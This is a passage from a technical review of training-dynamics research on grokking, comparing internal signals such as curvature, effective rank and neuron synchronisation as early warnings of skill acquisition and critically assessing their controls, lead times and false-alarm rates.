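A single number for the whole network can also obscure differences between its parts, so Wang and colleagues refined the LLC by varying only one attention head's weights at a time and keeping the rest fixed. In a two-layer, attention-only language model, the heads' LLC curves were similar at first and then separated, and an automatic grouping of the curves matched the heads' functions. Induction heads and bracket-matching heads in the second layer ended with low values, while heads that had memorised many common token sequences ended with high ones.

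The researchers also changed the text used to measure the loss. Two induction heads had nearly the same final value on general text, but one had a much higher value on computer code. When the researchers removed that head, many of the worst-affected predictions involved punctuation and special characters, so the measurement had picked up a real difference. But they classified the heads by their behaviour at the end of training, and the curves describe how heads separate without establishing that they separate before behaviour changes. In the sorting networks, the heads specialised and the LLC fell after the network had learned to sort.

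### Two updates in either order

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measures curvature without computing a Hessian. The method takes two batches of training examples, A and B. It applies a gradient step for A and then one for B, returns to the checkpoint, and applies the steps in the opposite order. On a uniform slope, both orders lead to the same place. If the slope changes from place to place, they usually don't. The commutator defect is

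D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the two end points, g_A and g_B are the gradients at the checkpoint, and η is the step size. Each measurement takes four gradient computations. Xu used the median of nine measurements on modular arithmetic, or 36 gradient computations per checkpoint.

For example, suppose there is one weight, currently 0, and the loss is ½(w − 1)² on batch A and ½(w + 1)² on batch B. With η = 0.1, a step on A and then B takes the weight to −0.01, and a step on B and then A takes it to 0.01. The end points are 0.02 apart, so D is 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 2. If the two minima are closer, at 0.1 and −0.1, the curvature is the same, but the gradients at the start are a tenth as large, and D is 20.

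The defect can therefore rise because gradients shrink, even if curvature stays the same. Gradients on the training set shrink when a network memorises it. Xu interprets the defect as a measure of curvature, but part of its rise could reflect memorisation.

Xu trained two-layer transformers on six operations modulo 97, using half of all pairs. The models grokked four of the operations, including addition and multiplication, but not the other two, which were more complicated. Xu defined the onset of the defect as the first step at which it exceeded both 20 and ten times its early value. In all 12 runs that grokked at the standard learning rate, the onset came 600 to 1,600 steps (1,117 on average) before test accuracy reached 90%.

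In the two operations that never grokked, the defect still rose to 30 to 50 times its early value, well past the tenfold rise that forms part of the threshold. It rose at least 513-fold in the runs that grokked, so a 100-fold threshold would have separated the two groups. But Xu found that the curves overlapped early on, and did not report how long before grokking the defect would cross a higher threshold.

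### Lead times on brackets and commands

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, repeated the measurements on two other tasks. In the Dyck task, the network reads 24 opening and closing brackets and reports how many are still open at each position. In SCAN, it turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The onset came before grokking in all 15 Dyck runs that grokked and in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked. The remaining SCAN run had no onset because the defect never crossed the threshold.

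The length of the lead depends heavily on the accuracy criterion. The main analysis requires test accuracy of 98% at three consecutive measurements. A second analysis in the same paper uses the first step at which test accuracy reaches 95%. The table compares the two criteria for three random starts on each task.

| Task | Onset of the defect | Test accuracy first reaches 95% | Test accuracy stays at 98% |
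|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 200 | 600 | 2,900 |
| Dyck | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
| Dyck | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 |
| SCAN | 700 | 3,000 | 6,500 |
| SCAN | 1,700 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| SCAN | 1,000 | 2,500 | 7,200 |

On Dyck, the average lead is 4,733 steps with the stricter criterion and 800 with the looser one. For most of the longer lead, the network was already close to solving the task.

Xu also fitted a power law to the lead times from runs with different learning rates:

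lead time = C × (grokking step)^α

The exponent α was 1.27 on modular arithmetic, 1.18 on SCAN and 1.13 on Dyck. An exponent above 1 means that the warning lead is a larger share of the time to grokking in slower runs. On modular arithmetic, that share grew from 24% at a learning rate of 0.003 to 95% at 0.00003.

This pattern would appear even if the onset had little to do with when grokking happens. On SCAN, the onset always came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. Because the onset varies so much less, the lead takes up a larger share of the run when grokking comes later. The power law also can't hold indefinitely, because with the constant fitted for SCAN, it gives a lead longer than the entire run once grokking takes more than about 39,000 steps.

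An observer also can't use the law to forecast grokking, because calculating the lead requires the grokking step, which is still unknown when a run crosses the threshold. Two SCAN runs with the same learning rate both crossed the threshold at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

The timing of some of Xu's other measures relative to grokking varied by task. One direction came to dominate the attention matrices shortly before grokking on modular arithmetic, but after it on Dyck and SCAN. The commutator defect's timing was more consistent, but the evidence that it avoids false alarms is weaker than the papers suggest. Xu reports no false positives on Dyck and SCAN because none of six control runs without weight decay grokked, but does not say in how many of those runs the defect crossed the threshold.

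### Suppressing and boosting movement off the main path

During training in the modular arithmetic runs, attention weights moved mostly along one line, which accounted for 68 to 83% of their variation. The differences measured by the commutator were almost entirely perpendicular to this main path. Chance would largely explain this, because the network has about 290,000 weights and Xu described the path with at most 24 directions. Those directions captured very little of the difference, but about two to three times as much as random directions did.

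To test whether movement off the path matters, Xu shrank the part of each gradient that pointed away from it. Shrinking that part by 75% delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, and removing all of it prevented grokking in each of the 12 runs. Xu also tried to boost the defect by repeatedly pushing the weights in the commutator direction, by 50 to 500 times the size of a gradient step, but all 27 runs still grokked at about the usual time.

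The results on the other two tasks are less uniform. These are the approximate grokking steps:

| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,200 | 9,500 to 17,500 | 2,900 |
| Push in the commutator direction | No change | Did not grok | 1,500 |
| Random noise at right angles to the gradient | Not tested in this form | 8,500 | 40% sooner |
| Remove movement off the main path | Did not grok | 28,500 | 4,500 |

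Suppression delayed or prevented grokking on every task. Boosting made no difference on modular arithmetic but roughly halved the time to grok on Dyck. Xu reports that noise sped up grokking on SCAN by 32%, but the 8,500 steps it took with noise is only 11% sooner than the fastest run without an intervention. In the separate learning-rate experiment, three SCAN runs without an intervention grokked by step 7,200 at the same learning rate. Grokking time also varies widely between random starts on Dyck, where runs without an intervention took between 2,900 and 7,500 steps at this learning rate.

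The suppression results show that the networks need to move in more directions than the few that describe their main path, but not that curvature in those other directions causes grokking. Restricting modular arithmetic runs to 16 random directions also prevented grokking, as Xu acknowledges. When the restriction was only partial, random directions caused almost no delay, which Xu takes as evidence that the learned path is special. But 16 random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so partially restricting a run to them shrinks nearly the whole gradient by the same factor. The runs used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients and would largely cancel that change.

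### Hessian eigenvalues and gradient rank

Billa also tested three other measures of curvature and gradients on the smallest network. The largest Hessian eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction. Gradient effective rank applies the entropy formula behind RankMe to the gradients of 200 separate examples. It is higher when the examples push the weights in more varied directions. Gradient covariance rank is a related measure, which Billa computed on only the first 50,000 weights to save time, so it favours the embeddings and early layers.

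The table gives the share of eight hard cases in which each measure changed before the network acquired the skill.

| Measure | Time per checkpoint | Changed first | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 1 second | 8 of 8 | Large swings between checkpoints |
| Gradient covariance rank | 6 seconds | 8 of 8 | Noisy |
| Gradient effective rank | 85 seconds | 3 of 8 | Usually changes too late |
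| LLC | 11 seconds | No event counted | Peaks early, then declines |

The Hessian eigenvalue for modular arithmetic swung between 200 and 1,600 within the first 2,000 steps, so an observer could not tell which swing mattered. The eigenvalue's perfect score also has the same weakness as RankMe's. Gradient effective rank reached its minimum between steps 5,700 and 9,400, after the network had learned the easier levels of the hard tasks. It also required by far the most computation of the four measures.

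### Avalanches in the gradients

*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026) uses a model of earthquakes to study how gradients are organised. The method links a network's parameters in an artificial random graph and gives each one its current gradient value. Any parameter whose value is in the top 10% by size passes 30% of that value to its neighbours. This can push the neighbours over the same threshold, so that they pass on part of their values too. The size of this "avalanche" is the total number of times parameters pass on part of their values, over up to 20 rounds.

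Wang repeats this for networks of different sizes and fits

largest avalanche ∝ N^D

If D is 1, doubling the number of parameters doubles the size of the largest avalanche. Random gradients gave a D of about 1 on every graph Wang tried. On addition modulo 59, D averaged 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 afterwards, so doubling the number of parameters multiplied the size of the largest avalanche by about 2.2 before grokking and 1.9 after.

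Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, found the opposite change on XOR, the two-bit version of parity, where D rose from 0.90 to 1.20. The network trained on all four possible inputs, so this was sudden learning without a separate test set rather than grokking in the usual sense. Given both results, neither a rise nor a fall in D is a general sign of learning.

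As a negative control, Wang examined modular addition runs that never grokked. Their D stayed above 1 throughout, and at epoch 100 (100 passes through the training data) it was 1.75, compared with 1.02 for the runs that grokked. Wang reports that the two groups separated 100 to 200 epochs before grokking and proposes D as an early warning. But the groups contained different mixtures of network sizes, which could affect D, since it is an exponent fitted across sizes. Across the study, networks also grokked anywhere from epoch 29 to epoch 3,000, so some may already have grokked when Wang compared the groups.

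A further control tested whether the probe affected the result, since in some runs Wang had fed the redistributed gradients back into training. Using the probe only on copies changed D by up to 0.14 on modular addition. Wang considers this change small, but both averages differ from 1 by less than that.

D cannot be calculated from a single run, which is the main obstacle for an observer. It requires networks of different sizes, and the runs that grokked show a clear crossing at 1 only when their records are aligned by the time each one grokked, not on an ordinary time axis.

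## When the gap closes: difficulty, size and depth

In Billa's networks, effective rank finished collapsing by about step 1,000, while the networks learned the skills anywhere from step 100 to step 56,000. A lead can therefore disappear just because the network learns a task quickly.

### Acquisition steps across six network sizes

The table shows acquisition steps from the six-network version of Billa's study, by number of parameters. A dash means the network did not meet the accuracy criterion during training.

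| Task | 405,000 | 1.8 million | 7.4 million | 25.2 million | 85 million | 151 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing, level 2 | 700 | 600 | 400 | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Sorting, level 2 | 1,100 | 900 | 900 | 700 | 900 | 500 |
| Sorting, level 3 | 1,500 | 1,800 | 1,700 | 1,500 | 1,700 | 1,600 |
| Multiplication, level 1 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 900 | 500 | 400 |
| Addition, level 1 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 800 |
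| Modular arithmetic, level 1 | 3,200 | 2,500 | 2,100 | 1,300 | 1,500 | 900 |
| Addition, level 3 | 7,500 | 10,500 | 6,900 | 11,500 | 7,900 | 13,000 |
| Modular arithmetic, level 3 | 16,000 | 9,100 | 8,100 | 6,200 | 6,000 | 5,800 |
| Multiplication, level 3 | – | 54,000 | 56,000 | 43,500 | 43,000 | – |

Networks of every size learned to reverse digits and to sort five numbers during the collapse or just after it, so the collapse had little or no lead over these skills. They learned level 3 modular arithmetic long after the collapse, but the gap shrank from about 15,000 steps in the smallest network to 4,800 in the largest. The smallest network learned level 1 multiplication at step 1,600, after the collapse, while the largest learned it at step 400, during the collapse.

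Billa's explanation is that difficulty depends on a network's capacity. The same task can be hard for a small network and easy for a large one, and the geometry should change first only when the task is hard for the network being trained.

Level 1 multiplication is the only hard case that the networks with 25.2 and 85 million parameters learned before step 1,000, so it probably accounts for the drop in their rate from 100% to 89% when all levels are counted. That comparison stops at 85 million parameters, but the 151-million-parameter network learned level 1 of all three hard tasks by step 900, so its rate could be as low as five of the eight hard cases it learned.

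The capacity explanation fits these cases, but it needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on how late a network learns the task. The benefit of size is also uneven. Every network took 1,500 to 1,800 steps to learn to sort eight numbers, and the largest took the longest to learn three-digit addition. Networks learned level 3 modular arithmetic 2.8 times faster as the number of parameters grew about 370-fold, but two thirds of the reduction in steps occurred between the two smallest networks.

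### What checkpoints 100 steps apart can show

Billa tested every skill at 100-step intervals up to step 10,000. If accuracy is below 50% at step 400 and above it at step 500, the network crossed the threshold somewhere between those steps. The timing of a minimum is less certain, because if the lowest recorded RankMe is at step 400, the true minimum could be anywhere between steps 300 and 500, even if the curve has only one dip.

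Suppose the recorded minimum is at step 400 and the recorded acquisition is at step 500. The skill could still have come first, with acquisition at step 410 and the true minimum at step 490. If the recorded acquisition is at step 600 instead, the crossing came after step 500, so the minimum must have come first. The smallest recorded gap that establishes the order is therefore 200 steps. For two threshold crossings, 100 steps would be enough.

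In four of the six networks, Billa measured RankMe less often than accuracy. The 7.4-million-parameter network has 76 RankMe measurements from about 206 checkpoints. If these were evenly spread, they would be about 270 steps apart early in training, and the recorded gap would have to be nearly 400 steps. This network learned to reverse digits at step 400, so the measurements could hardly have shown a lead on that task even if there was one. Billa acknowledges that sparse measurements can shift the estimated minimum by a few hundred steps. A shift of that size can change whether the minimum appears to come before or after a skill learned at step 600, though it matters little for one learned at step 6,000.

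More frequent checkpoints would help only up to a point, because accuracy is estimated from a limited number of test examples. With 1,000 examples, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If accuracy is rising by one point every 100 steps, an error of that size can shift the measured acquisition step by about 160 steps.

Measuring RankMe every 10 steps for the first 1,000 would still be an improvement, and at about one second per checkpoint it would take less than two minutes in the smallest network. Until someone does this, the lack of a measured lead on easy tasks shows only that any lead was short. Either the geometry or the skill could have come first.

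### Geometry that arrives with the skill

A gap can also be absent because the network uses the internal structure to do the task. For example, deciding where to break lines in fixed-width text requires counting characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, represents this count as a position along a curved path that spans only a few dimensions. Attention heads then transform the path to estimate how much room is left on the line.

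To see how such a path develops, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text (*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*). A path ordered by character count emerged at the same time as accurate predictions. Removing the directions that carry the count had no effect early in training, but did more and more damage as the path took shape.

The path is more clearly connected to the task than the collapse in Billa's networks is, yet it gave no advance warning. The circuit for modular addition also performs its task directly, but memorised answers hid its early growth. The line-break network may have had no competing solution to hide the path's effect.

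Chaudhari also found signs that the network was leaving a saddle point. Attention weights changed along only a few directions, and for a while the loss curved downwards in one direction. Smaller initial weights slowed the transition, as they do in the chain of multiplied weights. These signs are part of the same transition, so they do not show that internal signals come first either.

### Why Billa's networks cannot separate size from depth

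The number of parameters is not the only difference between Billa's networks. These are the settings for five of them:

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 2 | 128 | 0.0003 |
| 1.8 million | 4 | 192 | 0.0003 |
| 7.4 million | 6 | 320 | 0.0003 |
| 25.2 million | 8 | 512 | 0.0001 |
| 85 million | 12 | 768 | 0.0001 |

Width here is the length of each hidden state. Each row adds layers and width, and the learning rate falls to a third of its previous value between the third and fourth rows. The two largest of these networks also trained for twice as many steps as the others. An earlier acquisition step could therefore come from depth, width or their combination with the learning rate.

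Only the networks with 85 and 151 million parameters have the same depth, 12 layers. The larger one learned level 1 of all three hard tasks sooner, but took 13,000 steps to learn three-digit addition, compared with 7,900 for the smaller one. Chance could explain much of these differences. When Billa trained each size from three random starts, the point at which a network learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps. The variation was even larger for three-digit addition in the smallest network, which learned it at step 7,500 in the main results and at step 19,500 in the baseline for a separate experiment.

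The learning rate may also affect when the collapse happens. In the five networks above, it rose gradually from near zero over the first 1,000 steps, a common procedure called warm-up, and the collapse happened in the same period. The shared warm-up could be one reason why the collapse came at a similar time in networks of very different sizes, and why skills learned before step 1,000 are hard to separate from the collapse. Repeating the runs with a warm-up of 200 or 5,000 steps would show whether the timing of the collapse changes with the length of the warm-up.

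### A formula for grokking time

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured the effect of width separately from the learning rate, weight decay and amount of data. The study trained MLPs with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, with one run for each of 384 combinations of settings. Of these, 28 failed because training became unstable, and 297 of the remaining 356 grokked within 150,000 steps. The fitted law is

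T ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64)

where T is the step at which test accuracy first exceeds 95%, H is the width, D is the share of all examples in the training set, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. Larger values of all four make the network grok sooner. The last two columns follow from the exponents.

| Setting | Range | Exponent and standard error | Speed-up from doubling | Speed-up over the whole range |
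|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 128 to 512 | −0.27 ± 0.10 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Share of data | 30% to 97% | −2.04 ± 0.12 | 4.1 times | 11 times |
| Learning rate | 0.001 to 0.03 | −0.50 ± 0.04 | 1.4 times | 5.5 times |
| Weight decay | 0.1 to 3 | −0.64 ± 0.05 | 1.6 times | 8.8 times |

Width matters far less than data or weight decay. Kataria's *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for the Generalization Phase Transition in Grokking* also shows that wider networks need fewer steps but more computation. The computation per step grows roughly with the square of the width, so even with fewer steps, doubling the width multiplies the total computation by about 3.3.

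Faster grokking leaves less time between memorisation and generalisation for a signal to appear. In the sweep, that interval ranged from 100 steps to more than 100,000, and it shrank more than tenfold as weight decay rose from 0.1 to 3. This fits Golwala's finding that the class-distance ratio lost its lead with more training data. A signal can therefore seem to fail in one study and succeed in another partly because the studies used different amounts of data or weight decay.

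The exponents in Kataria's law are less general than the law suggests. Truong and colleagues' formula for the delay implies an exponent of −1 for both the learning rate and weight decay. A tenfold cut in the learning rate slowed their networks about 57-fold, whereas Kataria's law predicts a factor of 3.2. Kataria's fit also leaves out the 59 runs that had not grokked when training ended, some of which might just have been slow. A second model that included them gave the same direction for each effect.

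Kataria proposes that memorisation is stable when weight decay is below about 1.0. Nearly all runs at or above that value grokked, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. But some runs at 0.1 did grok, and with a limit of 150,000 steps, a very slow run looks the same as one that will never generalise.

The effect of width also depends on the other settings. Adding interactions between settings raised the share of variation in log T that Kataria's formula explains from 73% to 82%. The interaction term for width and learning rate is +0.35. Because the formula predicts log T, this means that higher learning rates shorten the wait less in wider networks, although Kataria takes it to mean that they help wider networks more.

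Kataria suggests that the law can predict grokking before training begins, without pilot runs. That is plausible for similar networks on the same two tasks, because the sweep effectively served as the pilot runs. The law has no term for depth, because every network had two hidden layers.

### Experiments that compare depths

*Deep Grokking* (Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi, 2024), an early study of depth, compared MLPs with 4, 8 and 12 layers, all 400 neurons wide, on images of handwritten digits. With 5,000 training images, training and test accuracy both rose later in deeper networks, and the delay between them was longest with 12 layers. With 7,000 images, the 4-layer network generalised without a delay, while test accuracy in the two deeper networks rose in two stages.

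Fan and colleagues also counted the directions in each layer's output whose strength exceeded a small cutoff. In the 12-layer network with limited data, this number began to fall as test accuracy began to rise, so the fall did not clearly come before grokking. With more data, the number rose during the first stage of improvement and fell during the second, so either change can accompany better performance. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar fall in the rank of the weights of a 12-layer network that grokked on the same images, but that experiment did not compare networks of different depths.

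Fan and colleagues strengthened their comparison by keeping the width equal, but the starting weights complicate it. To produce grokking, they made all the initial weights eight times larger than usual. In a ReLU network without biases, this multiplies the initial output by eight for every layer, or by about 4,000 with 4 layers and 69 billion with 12. Some of the extra delay may come from these larger outputs.

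Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, report that depth has an uneven effect on addition modulo 97. Four of five runs grokked with two layers, none with four and three of five with eight. However, the eight-layer network was also twice as wide, and it had layer normalisation and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Another experiment in the same paper shows that four layers are not an obstacle in themselves:

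| Settings for the four-layer network | Runs that grokked | Average delay after memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Width 256, learning rate 0.01, weight decay 0.002 | 0 of 5 | – |
| Width 512, learning rate 0.03, weight decay 0.0005 | 5 of 5 | 45,600 steps |

Even with the settings in the first row, only two of five runs grokked with ReLU neurons and three of five with tanh. Manir and Rupa suggest in one place that the failed networks were stuck in a memorising solution, and in another that weight decay kept them from memorising at all. The second explanation fits their records better, since none of the five runs is recorded as reaching 99% training accuracy. These networks failed before grokking could begin, so we can learn little from them about how depth affects the delay.

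Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, report a much larger study of depth, but it measures a different outcome. They trained 4,084 networks, with up to 64 layers, to imitate a linear map from only 32 examples. They counted a network as permanently collapsed if the hidden states in its narrowest layer were nearly one-dimensional and stayed that way. Their test combines effective rank with stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.03, which would suggest a complete collapse. But their effective rank is 1.9, above the cutoff of 1.5.

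Permanent collapse became more common with depth. It affected 44% of ordinary nonlinear networks but only 9% of those with residual connections. In a repeat of part of the study with three random starts, every network that collapsed permanently was already nearly one-dimensional at the first measurement, after a single training step. Depth therefore affected whether these networks could start learning, and the collapse did not develop during a plateau before learning. In half of that part of the study, the starting weights had only one direction, which raised the collapse rate from 29% to 54%.

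Gowda and Mittal found a related pattern in transformers trained to classify small images. The table shows averages over eight runs for each combination of row and architecture.

| Layers | Effective rank with residual connections | Test accuracy | Effective rank without them | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73 | 76% | 30 | 68% |
| 6 | 71 | 72% | 23 | 63% |
| 9 | 75 | 77% | 14 | 49% |

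These values are for the deepest layer at the end of training. In networks without residual connections, both effective rank and accuracy fell as depth increased, although the rank varied widely between runs. Neither declined consistently in networks with residual connections. Billa's transformers also have residual connections, and their hidden states recovered after the early collapse, so the permanent collapse in Gowda and Mittal's networks is probably a different process.

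### A predicted effect of depth

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a theory in which deeper networks should grok later. They study linear networks in which weight decay can trap the network in a state that ignores a useful feature. For one feature of strength s, with L equal weights whose product is P, the loss including weight decay is

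½(s − P)² + (Lβ/2) × P^(2/L)

where β is the strength of weight decay. The first part rewards learning the feature and the second penalises the weights it requires. With three or more layers, the penalty initially grows faster than the benefit as P rises from zero. The loss has to increase before it can fall, and the height of that increase is the barrier. For s = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula gives these barriers:

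| Layers | Barrier |
|---|---|
| 2 | None |
| 3 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.064 |

In the theory, random variation between training batches helps the network cross the barrier, and the waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier's height. Ersoy and Wiesner measured the waiting time at five learning rates, with 50 random starts for each. The logarithm of the waiting time was an almost perfectly linear function of the inverse of the learning rate, as the theory predicts. But every network had three layers, so the prediction about depth remains untested.

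The theory may also not apply to ordinary grokking. From random initial weights, the network learned both features in about 10 passes through the data. It took about 5,500 passes only when the researchers started it in the trapped state. The modular arithmetic networks of Nanda and colleagues, Kataria, and Manir and Rupa all grokked while using the whole training set at every step, so they had no variation between batches, which is the source of noise the theory relies on.

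### Which claims about depth have been tested

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Deeper networks grok later | Fan and colleagues tested this on images at equal width, but initial outputs also grew with depth |
| Four-layer MLPs cannot grok modular addition | Manir and Rupa found that they can with different settings |
| Permanent collapse is more common in deeper networks | Gowda and Mittal tested this directly, and residual connections greatly reduced the problem |
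| Higher barriers delay grokking in deeper networks | Ersoy and Wiesner inferred this from a formula and tested only three layers |
| Depth changes the lead time of an internal signal | None of these studies tested it, and Billa's networks differ in width as well |

To test the last claim directly, researchers could train networks of the same width with, for example, 2, 4, 8 and 12 layers on one task. They would need to keep the initial outputs at a similar size and find a suitable learning rate for each depth. They would also need several random starts and frequent measurements of both the internal signal and accuracy, since a difference of a few hundred steps could otherwise come from chance or from the spacing of the checkpoints.

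## What a lead in time proves: controls, false alarms and interventions

An internal change that comes before a skill may help cause the skill. It may also be a by-product of whatever does cause it, or something that happens early in every run, whether or not the network learns. The order of events is the same in each case, so researchers need other checks to tell them apart:

- fix the measure, its threshold and the definition of the event before looking at the runs, because otherwise it is easy to pick a combination that gives a lead
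- compute the signal on untrained networks, to see how high it is without any learning
- include runs that never learn the task, to measure false alarms
- compare the signal with an obvious early event, such as the end of memorisation
- test whether networks in which the signal comes earlier also learn earlier
- change the signal itself, keep everything else as similar as possible, and see whether the skill arrives at a different time

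Repeating an experiment doesn't replace these checks. Across three random starts, effective rank reached its minimum before acquisition in all 54 of the hard cases that Billa counted, but a fixed marker at step 1,000 would probably have come before acquisition just as often. In five modular addition runs by Nanda and colleagues, memorisation was complete by about step 1,400 each time, always before grokking. The grokking step varied between runs, though, so memorisation could not have predicted which run would grok first.

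### The synchronisation claim and its withdrawal

In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) applied most of these checks to the claims in the paper's first version, and the main claims failed them. The first version, from June 2026, studied transformers learning modular addition. Sivasankar averaged each neuron's activity over all inputs with the same answer, found the neuron's strongest frequency, and measured how many neurons shared the same one. This synchronisation preceded grokking by an average of 1,722 steps, and Sivasankar called it a causal precursor.

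The causal evidence came from experiments on three runs, each with a different modulus. In the run modulo 97, the neurons were already synchronised at step 1,000, when Sivasankar split the run into copies with different strengths of weight decay. The copies with strengths of 1, 2 and 3 grokked after another 3,000, 1,500 and 1,000 steps respectively. The other two runs showed a similar pattern, so stronger weight decay probably shortens the wait, as other studies have found. But all copies of a run had identical synchronisation at the split, so the experiments could not show what would have happened with more or less of it. In the run modulo 97, training accuracy had also reached 100% by step 1,000, so the result could equally support memorisation as the precursor.

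The significance test failed for a different reason. It was meant to compare the measured synchronisation with the values obtained after shuffling the labels, but in the main run every shuffle gave the same value, apart from rounding error (the standard deviation was at most 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶). The test therefore could not show how much synchronisation could arise by chance.

The first version also contained a warning sign, because a network without attention to combine the two numbers synchronised at step 500 but had not grokked after 15,000 steps. The paper also gave two different times for synchronisation in one run, step 2,500 in a table and step 1,000 in the discussion. A reader pointed out inconsistencies of this kind, and Sivasankar no longer relies on any of the results for addition.

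The October revision uses new runs on multiplication and on six small groups, with rules fixed before the main experiments. Memorisation came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, and its average lead was longer than that of any synchronisation signal. The correlation between the times of synchronisation and grokking was only 0.18, so the time of synchronisation accounted for about 3% of the variation in the time of grokking and would have helped very little in predicting it.

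### What survived the revision

The revision's main positive result concerns how researchers order the answers before looking for waves in neuron activity. Modular multiplication becomes adding exponents if each number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 before repeating. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁶, which brings the cycle back to 1. If a neuron's activity follows a smooth wave along this sequence, it looks irregular when the answers are listed from 1 to 6.

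Sivasankar analysed the same activity in the order of powers, in the usual order and in random orders. In all 60 networks trained on multiplication modulo 59, 97 or 113, synchronisation reached 0.50 earlier in the order of powers than in the other orders. In the paper's first version, synchronisation on multiplication seemed to come 10,000 steps after grokking, but that analysis averaged over inputs with the same sum instead of the same product.

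The 60 out of 60 somewhat overstates the evidence, because scores in the wrong orders can hardly reach the threshold. A layer in which all neurons share one frequency scores only about 0.35 to 0.40 in those orders. Untrained networks also favour the order of powers. With p = 97, 95% of them scored below 0.238 in that order and below 0.051 in the usual one. Random noise gave 0.023, so a comparison with noise alone would have made an untrained network look highly organised.

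Sivasankar therefore also required each reading to rise by the same amount above its own untrained level. The order of powers still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each modulus, which is good evidence that researchers can detect structure earlier by looking for it in the task's own terms. The comparable result for other groups was less uniform, holding under every version of the equal-rise test for four of the six groups, under seven of ten versions for the fifth, and under none for the sixth.

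The revision also corrects two errors that could easily affect other studies. The first was in an unpublished draft, which required a score of 0.80 from a control measure but only 0.50 from the main measure. On one group, the control preceded grokking in 1 of 20 runs with a threshold of 0.80 and in 19 of 20 with a threshold of 0.50. Sivasankar found the second error by building an artificial layer in which every neuron had the same frequency. The layer should have scored 1.00 but scored 0.52, because the measure treated two equivalent descriptions of that frequency as different and rounding error split the neurons between them.

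*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) contains a similar warning about fitted curves. It fits an S-shaped curve to the synchronisation between attention heads in each of 50 runs. The fits looked good, explaining a median of 84% of the variation, but in 16 runs the curve had flattened into a constant along the plateau. Limiting the parameters to plausible values left 34 fits and lowered the median to 63%.

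### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a signal appears in 95% of runs that will learn a task and in 20% of runs that will not, and that 10% of all runs learn it. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 will learn the task, and the signal appears in 95 of them. It also appears in 180 of the other 900, and these are false alarms. Of the 275 runs with the signal, only 95, or about 35%, learn the task.

The answer depends heavily on how common learning is:

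| Share of runs that learn the task | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 98% |

A signal will therefore look more reliable in a study where nearly every run groks than it would where success is rare. In the 10% example, the signal's absence is more informative than its presence, because only 5 of the 725 runs without it later learn the task.

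In that example, 90% of alarms would be right only if the signal appeared in no more than about 1.2% of the runs that fail. Confirming such a low rate would take about 250 failed runs with no alarms. None of the studies of curvature or effective rank comes close to that. Even if all six of Xu's control runs on brackets and commands had stayed below the threshold, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. On modular arithmetic, Xu found that the curvature signal also grew for operations the network never grokked.

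A second measurement can help explain some false alarms. Truong and colleagues found that spectral entropy fell in an MLP that did not grok. In their transformers, entropy fell as the hidden states aligned with the kind of waves that the addition circuit uses, with an average correlation of −0.82 before grokking. In the MLP, that alignment was only about 0.05 at the end of training. The fall in entropy showed that the hidden states had become concentrated in fewer directions, but not that those directions were useful. Because the two measurements were so strongly correlated in the transformers, they don't count as independent evidence there.

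### Lead times and false alarms together

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) report both lead times and false alarms for the same rules. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 for up to 6,000 steps. Every two steps, they recorded the log-probability the network gave the correct answer on each of 100 training examples, and summarised the 100 values with 19 quantiles. For each 500-step window, they fitted a linear model of how the quantiles change over time. The model's relative error, called the residual, is high when the outputs change in a way the model cannot reproduce.

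The main alarm goes off when the residual exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows. The table compares it with two simpler rules on five runs that grokked and twelve that did not. An alarm counts as a success only if it comes before test accuracy reaches 99%.

| Residual needed for an alarm | Grokking runs caught | False alarms in other runs | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
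| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
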